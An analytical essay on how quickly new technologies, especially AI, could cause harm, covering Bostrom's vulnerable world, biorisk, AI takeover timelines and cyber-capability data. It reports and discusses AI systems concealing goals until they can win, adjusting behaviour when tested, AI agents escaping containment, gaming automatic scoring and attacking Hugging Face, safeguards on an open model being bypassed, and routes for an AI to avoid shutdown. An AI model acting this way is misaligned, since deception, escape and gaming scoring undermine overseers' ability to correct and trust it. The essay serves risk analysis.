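With cryptography, the defence happened to come first. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if humanity discovered a technology with no good defence. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

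Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He attributes the danger to three features of the present world. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Countries have no reliable way to solve problems that need all of them to cooperate. And people's motives vary so widely that at least a few would use a destructive technology no matter how much they suffered for it.

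His best-known example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make from common materials. They actually need rare material that takes a large industrial effort to produce, but physicists didn't know that before they did the research.

Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that the urn of possible inventions contains a black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity's survival so far is some evidence that black balls are rare. Faster science would mean more draws per year. If the number of black balls stays the same, the chance of eventually drawing one doesn't change, but people have less time to improve their institutions before it happens.

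### Why the same inventions become more dangerous when they come faster

The speed of science matters even if every danger has a defence and inventions come in the same order. Suppose that a defence takes ten years to deploy, however fast science moves, and that an attacker can use a dangerous technology as soon as it exists. The table shows how many years people go unprotected at the normal pace of science and at ten times that pace.

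| Order of inventions at the normal pace | Unprotected years, normal pace | Unprotected years, science ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 20 years before danger | 0 | 8 |
| Defence 5 years before danger | 5 | 9.5 |
| Both at once | 10 | 10 |
| Danger 5 years before defence | 15 | 10.5 |
| Danger 20 years before defence | 30 | 12 |

In the top row, a lead of 20 years shrinks to two, so the danger arrives when the defence is only a fifth deployed. In the bottom row, faster science helps a great deal, because people wait two years for the defence to be invented instead of twenty. As science speeds up, every row moves towards ten years, the time that deployment takes. Faster discovery therefore makes people less safe from dangers they had foreseen and safer from those that would have arrived before they had a defence.

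This leaves out how many dangers people have to handle at once. If a new one comes every ten years and each takes ten years to deal with, people face about one at a time. If one comes every year, they face about ten, and the same engineers and officials may have to work on all of them.

### When faster defence makes up for faster attack

The usual objection to these concerns is that defenders will gain as much from AI as attackers do. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) quotes an August open letter whose signatories say AI is already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years. They describe a "defenders' window" in which decisive action could make the digital world much safer.

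The objection is strongest where the defence is information that can spread as fast as the attack. If AI finds a flaw in a web browser, it can write the fix, and a billion devices can install it overnight. Defenders also do better if they look for flaws first, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, or if one defence stops a whole class of attacks. AI could also shorten deployment. Much of the work of replacing old cryptography is finding the code that uses it and rewriting that code, which AI does well.

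Faster science doesn't provide protection in time when the defence needs new equipment, long safety tests or action by millions of people. AI can't rewrite an algorithm that is fixed in a chip, and it can't do much to speed up replacements unless it also comes to run the factories. Attackers may also need only one system that nobody has updated. Defenders with better science can still lose if they take much longer than attackers to use it.

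### Biological risk

Biology combines several of these disadvantages. An infection spreads without help from whoever released it, and nobody can recall it. Developing a defence takes a long time even when the science is fast. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all of that time, and most of the world waited even longer for a vaccine.

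It is uncertain how much AI adds to the danger, and published assessments have quickly gone out of date. In a 2024 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked teams to plan a fictional biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts judged the two sets of plans about equally workable. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded that no AI tool could yet design a new virus from scratch. Six months later, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford announced that they had made working viruses from AI designs. This made the Academies' general conclusion out of date, although the new viruses infect only bacteria.

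AI companies have become more worried in their own assessments of this risk. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies said they had no definitive evidence that their models could do this, but today's models are far more capable.

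The assessments agree more about the obstacles an attacker still faces. Someone has to obtain materials and do skilled physical work without getting caught, and even a good written plan can't replace practice. These obstacles are the main reason to expect biological harm to follow new AI abilities more slowly than computer attacks do. But this protection depends on the work staying hard to learn, and an AI that could coach a beginner through each mistake would weaken it without making any scientific discovery.

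## How quickly could an AI far more capable than people take control?

A person who uses AI to build a weapon still has to do the physical work without getting caught. In an AI takeover, the AI itself is the attacker. It has goals its makers didn't intend, and it takes control because people might otherwise stop it. If AI research had already produced a system capable of this, how long the takeover took would depend mainly on how far ahead of its rivals the system was and how much it still needed people.

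### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked when one project, or the AI it had built, could get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else, and answered that this depends largely on takeoff speed. Competing companies tend to stay within months of each other. A lead of a few months is small if abilities double every year, but large if they double every month. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined a leading company with competitors 3 to 9 months behind. The table shows how much more capable the leader would be.

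| Time for abilities to double | Advantage with a 3-month lead | Advantage with a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 512 times |

Nobody knows which of these advantages would be decisive. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to take over the world. Bostrom thought an AI might show less restraint. Unlike a government, an AI might not have to persuade many people to go along with such an attempt, and it might not worry about what would happen if it failed.

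Bostrom's AI would get its lead from what he called cognitive superpowers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, summarises them in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. The AI could do AI research, break into software, manipulate people, make money, plan better than any person and design weapons that are quick and cheap to build. In Bostrom's main scenario, it prepares in secret and acts openly only when it no longer needs to hide, so nearly all the time before it causes harm would be spent on preparation that nobody sees.

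### Why open conflict might be short

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take this argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They start from the fact that engineers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and that training produces hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody can read. Training rewards success, so the model comes to act as if it wants to succeed, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win. Developers can't precisely choose the goals it ends up pursuing. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) repeats the book's comparison with evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but left people craving ice cream and Doritos.

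A superintelligence with strange goals would have little use for people and some reason to want them out of the way, since they could switch it off or build a competitor. It would also understand that revealing this too early would get it switched off, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to be helpful until it is confident of winning. By the time people knew they were in a conflict, they would mostly have lost. The book compares the fight to "a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing down the firepower of a modern military."

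Even so, the book's own example takes years. In it, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic that itself lasts for years, improves itself into a superintelligence and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares think a new superintelligence would probably need people at first. They are much more certain about who would win than about how long it would take.

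Kraus notes that Sable, the AI in the story, can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends. Claude has now proved the hypothesis with a mathematician guiding the approach, but METR found that AI still can't do the most important parts of model training by itself. So a model can be better than people at mathematics and still lack most of Sable's other abilities.

The claim that a superintelligence would wait until it was sure to win rests on argument alone, but there is some evidence for the weaker claim that an AI's good behaviour in a test may not last. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano says that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. This falls far short of keeping a plan secret for years.

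Recent incidents seem to suggest that AI systems would act before they are strong enough to win. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, describe AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July. Those agents were nowhere near strong enough to win, but they acted anyway and people found out. However, a system that did wait would leave no incident to report, so these cases show only that some AI systems act too early, not that all would.

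### A takeover without superintelligence

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity even if no single system were smarter than a person. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. In his example, developers build the first human-level AI around 2036, and the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, so their numbers would keep growing.

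He asks the reader to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming even though the attackers had no bodies on Earth. AIs could similarly pay, persuade or threaten people to act for them, or operate machines remotely.

The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation one assumes it takes to train and run an AI. Forethought's figures, 10^28 calculations to train the first AI able to automate AI research and 10^24 for a person's lifetime of learning, give a much lower number than Karnofsky's. Spread over thirty years, a lifetime of learning takes 10^15 calculations a second. If each AI needs that much, the computation used for training could run about 300,000 copies for a year, roughly a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. That is the workforce of a very large company,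 but it would be no match for humanity. If the number then grew at MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of 25-fold a year, it would reach nearly 190 million after two years. So the lower figure delays Karnofsky's scenario by about two years but doesn't rule it out.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies would work together against people, to show what would happen if they did. Nobody has observed anything like that on the scale he describes. If the copies had different goals, or if many of them sided with people, we could predict little about who would win from their total number.

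### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of slow takeoff based on economic growth, warned of "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months" and confirmed that he meant AI taking over or disempowering humanity (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers move at full speed without precautions that slow them down much. Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen.

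He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development. If takeover within the year would require superintelligence, these numbers imply that an unslowed project that reached it would have at least a 30% chance of losing control within the same year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying it is urgent to find out whether such an AI is "three months or six months or 12 months" away.

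Christiano's main reason is recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). In the scenario Christiano described, as summarised in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026), a group of AI agents gains control of the company that made them and copies itself to computers outside the company. Billions of highly capable copies then take over the systems that run on the internet, and finally overthrow the US government.

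The first half of this warning has more evidence behind it than the second. METR's assessment and the mathematical results support the idea that AI research is speeding up, but only argument supports the step from a superintelligence inside a company to the fall of a government. The 10% is Christiano's judgement about both halves together.

Other informed people give lower odds on the first step. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. If Erdil's 20% were spread evenly over the two years, it would be about 10% a year, and multiplying that by the 30% implied by Christiano's numbers would give about a 3% risk of takeover in the next year. Mowshowitz is between the two and considers it realistic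 but unlikely that people will pass the point of no return in 2027.

### Three dates that people run together

"AI could take over within a year" might refer to any of three dates. The first is when an AI becomes able to seize control. The second is when people can see that it has done so. The third is when it could survive without human labour, because machines it controls can run power stations, make chips and repair each other.

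The gaps between these dates could be long. An AI that could take control might wait because its chances were improving or because it still needed people to run the power supply. After taking control, it might rule through human officials who believed they were in charge. Other losses of control might have no clear beginning, since people could hand over decisions one at a time.

Human extinction would require further steps after an AI took control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why efforts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail, even though people live in many places and in very different circumstances. An AI that needed human labour would have a practical reason to keep people alive. That might give people some bargaining power, but only if they knew that the AI needed them and could collectively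 refuse to work.

The time people have to respond depends mostly on when an AI first becomes able to take control, because after that it may be too late to stop it, even if nothing looks different for years.

### The race ending of AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario has two endings, one in which people slow down and one in which they keep racing. The race ending shows how far apart the three dates could be. In October 2027, a committee at the fictional company OpenBrain learns that its best AI seems to be working against it. With China close behind, the committee decides to keep using the system. By the end of the year, that AI has designed a much more capable successor that is loyal to it instead of to OpenBrain.

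In 2028 the new AI advises the US government and wins people's trust. The government sets up special zones where AI directs the construction of factories and robots. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange an apparent peace treaty that really divides power between them. By 2030 the robots can run the economy without people, and in the middle of the year the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

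In this story, people lose control around the end of 2027, but most don't find out until they are dying two and a half years later. The AI spends that time building an economy that doesn't need them. People help build it because the factories make them rich and each country fears falling behind the other.

Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025 as their best guess. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played companies and governments, and on feedback from over a hundred people. In November 2025 they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were somewhat later. Expert feedback can remove obvious mistakes from such a story but can't show that dozens of events would happen in that order, so the two and a half years are best treated as an example of how long the gap might be.

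### How fast AI-run industry could grow

That gap depends on factories, power plants and robots, which take longer to build than software. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that faster research would probably also lead to explosive industrial growth. Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimated how fast in *The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought published in 2025. At first AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that, with today's physical technology and unlimited AI labour, robots and the factories that build them could double in number about once a year. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

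Even if the number of robots doubles every year, it takes a long time to grow large from a small start. Suppose an AI needs 100 million capable robots to keep its own power, chip and robot industries going. This number and the starting numbers in the table are invented.

| Robots at the start | Time if they double every year | Time if each doubling is 20% quicker than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 years | 4.5 years |
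| 1 million | 6.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 million | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |

The AI would become independent of people much sooner if they had already built millions of robots for their own use. Chips could be harder to make than robots, because even existing kinds require very pure chemicals and specialised parts from many countries.

Forethought bases its estimate of yearly doubling on what is known about existing factories and machines, but no country has ever run an industry without people. The estimate for microscopic machines is far more speculative because it relies partly on how fast living things reproduce, and nobody has built a general-purpose machine of that kind.

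So a takeover would probably take years from today's starting point if the AI needed independent industry, but it could be much quicker if the AI used existing human industry, because it would need to control only the people who run it.

### Does more intelligence keep adding power?

Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. The cleverest people rarely run countries, and beyond some point a better plan may add little if the planner lacks money, weapons or allies. If intelligence has diminishing returns, an AI ten times as capable as a person might be only slightly harder to resist than one twice as capable.

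Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, reply that nothing makes progress stop near the human level. Within a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. This is good evidence that AI can pass human ability quickly, but weaker evidence that it could take control quickly, because Go has fixed rules and a program can practise it millions of times against itself. Even in Go, an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a leading program in 14 out of 15 games in 2023 by using a weakness that other researchers had found with a computer. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect people to find such a weakness in a superintelligence. They may be right, but the Go program had one even though it was also far better than any human player.

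Even if greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, those returns could still be large enough for an AI to take control. Kokotajlo has pointed to the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire, where a few hundred soldiers with moderate advantages overthrew a state of millions. The conquest took Cortés about two and a half years, and he was helped by smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies. The example supports the idea that a small force can win by recruiting its opponent's enemies, but it is poor support for a takeover in days.

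### Plans that nobody can rehearse

Complicated plans usually fail the first time. Engineers test prototypes and armies hold exercises because no one can predict everything by thinking alone. Kraus doubts that even a superintelligence could quickly invent something like microscopic self-copying factories, especially if it were only moderately better than people.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, that intelligence lets you learn more from each experiment and run more of them at once. According to Kraus's account of their reply, a superintelligence would also use simulations and build wide safety margins into its designs. It would use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. All of this would help, and people already do some of it. But it doesn't remove slow steps that depend on one another, and it helps least with people, since nobody can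 reliably simulate how a government will react to being overthrown.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people will get only one chance to align a superintelligence, because the systems they can safely test are too weak to kill everyone. An AI would likewise get only one chance to take over, because people would probably respond to a failed attempt by shutting it down. A careful AI would therefore take longer to prepare, and a careless one might fail in public and give people a warning.

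Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, grants that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all. A ten-step plan works about 35% of the time if each step works 90% of the time, and about 90% of the time if each step works 99% of the time. The plan's chance of success therefore depends on how reliable one thinks a superintelligence would be, and nobody can measure that yet.

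An AI might also have more than one plan. If it had three independent plans, each with a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 72% of the time. That assumes the AI could still try another plan after one had failed, but people might shut it down first.

### Cutting off the hardware

An AI runs on computers that need electricity, so people could in principle turn it off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but he thinks a large population of AIs would eventually get computers that people couldn't reach, probably with the help of human allies. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem. Both replies depend on people not acting early. While a dangerous system is still confined to a few known data centres, switching it off should work, provided the people in charge know they need to and are willing to lose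 whatever the system does for them. If hospitals, banks and armies had come to depend on it, turning it off would do great damage.

Christiano expects people to disagree about what is happening. Gibbs reports that Christiano's Toronto lectures described an AI that recruits human allies and plays people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the problem was the AI, the government or a technology company. A shutdown that needs wide public support could then take weeks or fail, even if the machines would stop within seconds of losing power.

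Steckler, who commanded an army company, thinks taking on a military would be slow. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. People operate nearly all of its military equipment, and most of it isn't connected to the internet. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment, and says AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The military would have to replace much of this equipment with machines that AI can control, and the military changes slowly, with some US cavalry units still riding horses in the 1940s.

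This is strong evidence against a quick military victory with weapons that exist today, but weaker evidence against the other routes Steckler lists. An AI might build its own arsenal, which would probably take years, judging by the arithmetic on robots. Or it might persuade or threaten leaders into ordering their forces to stand down, so nobody would have to disable the helicopters. Steckler answers that a takeover needs several unlikely things to happen together while people become more alert to AI risks, but this assumes they would have time to do so.

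People may also have AI on their side. Kraus expects there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time a full superintelligence exists, and some might help to stop it. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, argues that discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative messages as spam filters block junk. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power protects people only if the AIs don't side with each other against humans. The other AIs' help would therefore depend on whether developers had aligned them.

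More facts about today's systems may not settle these disputes. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the arguments of guests on a popular podcast. They found that optimists and pessimists about extinction disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology but disagree about how fast new abilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

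## How long have new AI capabilities taken to cause harm so far?

No AI has tried to overthrow a government, so nobody can measure how long that would take. Computer security has the best record of new AI abilities leading to real harm. Researchers test models on simulated networks, which shows roughly when each ability appeared, and victims and government agencies report attacks. The harms so far have fallen far short of catastrophe, so the table gives only the time from each new ability to the first known harm. Irreversible damage on a large scale would usually take longer.

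| Case | When the ability was first known | First known harm | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks reported in the UK | April 2026 | September 2026 | About five months, if the attacks needed that ability |
| Breach reports in Japan | April 2026 | By October 2026 | Up to six months, but AI's share is unknown |
| Two flaws in PHP | Unknown | Within five days of the fixes, on decoy servers | Unknown |
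| Break-in at Hugging Face | Unknown | July 2026 | Unknown, but no release came first |
| Breaking into a hardened network | November 2026 | None reported | Unknown |

### Dating the ability

The April date comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. One of its simulated networks, The Last Ones, imitates a small, poorly defended company. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was the second.

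AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

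AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test is good evidence that AI can get through strong defences when nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that it could do so at a company whose security staff would notice an intruder and respond.

The abilities are also older than the test dates. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Before the first Astra model came out, OpenAI had already said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and a test that takes that long can easily be finished after models gain the ability it measures.

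### Attacks by people

For months after April, officials saw software makers fixing record numbers of flaws but no comparable rise in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that this was still the case on 22 September, and *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same on 3 November. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

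These statements may be consistent, because attacks could rise markedly but much less than repairs. But they suggest that an increase can last two months or more before anyone publicly confirms it.

April to September is about five months, but the attackers may not have needed a model as good as Mythos Preview. The NCSC says they used automated hacking software, originally built for testing defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. If models from 2025 were good enough for these attacks, the true interval is longer than five months.

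Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. AI reportedly played a part in many of these breaches, but the count also includes breaches that didn't involve AI. A single attack on a supplier shared by many firms could also produce many reports at once. The rise is too big to ignore, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the time between a new AI capability and the harm it causes.

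Defenders fared better in the October scare over PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) describes how security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws, and how PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

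By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK reported no mass exploitation. The first successful attacks therefore came at most five days after the fixes. It is unknown how long before the attacks AI first became able to find such flaws, because earlier models might have found them too, and an attacker who found them that way would have kept quiet.

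### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without any human attacker directing them. OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of security problems, some of which may be impossible to solve. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
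|---|---|
| May | Activity leading up to the attack begins |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

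About 1,200 agents had been using an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days before writing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines what the agents did and why. The agents could already cheat to get answers to the test problems. They were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it.

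OpenAI hasn't publicly established when its models first became able to do this, so outsiders can't calculate the full interval between capability and harm. But an unreleased internal research prototype led the attack, so anyone counting from the model's public release would have started after the harm happened.

This was the most serious of several such incidents over the summer. In his September article, Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

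### How soon open models catch up

A company that offers a model only through its own service can refuse harmful requests and ban users. It loses that control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and keep a copy permanently. Developers can control who uses a new capability for roughly as long as open models take to match it, unless someone steals a closed model first.

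Epoch AI's latest estimate, from 16 October, is that open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models in computer security. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from security tests. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that between GPT-5.4 from March, at 157, and GPT-5.5 from April, at 162. The best closed models score 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

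However, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so it was only four to five months behind those models at release. Epoch's figure is longer because it counts up to October. The shorter figure matters more for defenders because that is how long they had before anyone could download a comparable model.

Other estimates are similar:

- Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, an Anthropic study, compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. They also got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and Epoch scores GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so "comparable" may be slightly generous.
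- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for open models released in most of 2025.
- CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on security tasks.

Epoch AI finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months across all abilities since January 2026. Public benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, compared with four to six months on public ones.

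AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close a month later. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would appear between March and June 2027. Running it might still take expensive equipment, but Epoch AI found in a 2025 review that the best models that could run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier.

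The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap created by a lag of a few months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of security task a model can reliably finish had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model five months behind the best one can finish tasks slightly less than half as long. If the doubling time were one month, it could finish tasks only 1/32 as long. Defenders with the best models would have a much bigger advantage over attackers with open models, but they would also have only five months to prepare for attackers who could complete tasks 32 times as long as before.

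### Falling cost

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that trend carries over to Zero Energy, the median cost of a break-in will fall from $168 to about $13 after one year and about $1 after two.

The trend may not carry over, because costs fall at very different rates on different tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that costs fall about 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold a year on another. A cost of $168 would fall to $52 after a year at the slower rate and to $7 at the faster one.

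AISI's comparison of open and closed models gives more direct evidence from security tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12, a saving of about 2.5-fold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months after Claude Opus 4.5, cut the cost from $12.50 to 28 cents, a saving of about 45-fold. A 13-fold fall in cost in a year therefore looks plausible for security work but is far from certain.

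$168 is already trivial to a criminal targeting one large company, so further price drops matter more to criminals who attack everyone they can reach. Breaking into 10,000 companies would cost $1.68 million at $168 each, but $130,000 at $13 each. Many small firms that aren't worth attacking today would become worth it. Cheaper AI may therefore increase the number of victims more than the damage to each one.

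### The race between finding and repairing flaws

The ability to find software flaws does no harm if defenders fix each flaw before anyone exploits it. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders in the months before open models caught up, and that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Linux developers fixed over a thousand in October alone.

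Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because a published fix shows them where the flaw was, and users' computers remain vulnerable until the update reaches them. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open model could attack during this period in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. GLM-5.3 compromised all six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public at the time. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took less than 48 hours, and the fastest took 12 hours.

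This was harder than you would guess from those numbers. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch reported it. A similar effort against Google's Chrome failed.

Firefox and Chrome now send out updates weekly. The table shows how often an attacker would have a working attack before the update arrived, assuming developers publish fixes at random times during the week and every user installs the update immediately.

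| Time the attacker needs | Weekly updates | Daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Never | Never |
| 2 days | 71% of fixes | Never |
| 12 hours | 93% of fixes | 50% of fixes |

Weekly updates were fast enough when an attack took a month of expert work, but they mostly aren't against an attacker who needs only two days. Daily updates would be fast enough. Users often install updates late, so in practice they are more exposed than this comparison implies. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to send out, which would close the gap between a fix becoming public and users being able to install it, without requiring faster updates.

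Defenders have trouble using AI as freely as attackers do. David Chismon of the NCSC thinks this imbalance will let attacks grow for now, because automated defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Open models do help some victims, such as Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in.

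### The case that adoption is slow

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument that AI's effects will come slowly. They separate progress in AI methods from the later steps of building useful products, getting people to adopt them and reorganising work around them. The later steps depend on how fast people and institutions change, so better models don't speed them up much. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Safety requirements slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

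Narayanan and Kapoor count AI as a normal technology, but they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they don't think AI's effects will be small. To counter misuse, they prefer strengthening defences to restricting who can have a model, partly because tools that find flaws can help defenders more than attackers. Narayanan uses the same argument to doubt that AI research will change suddenly.

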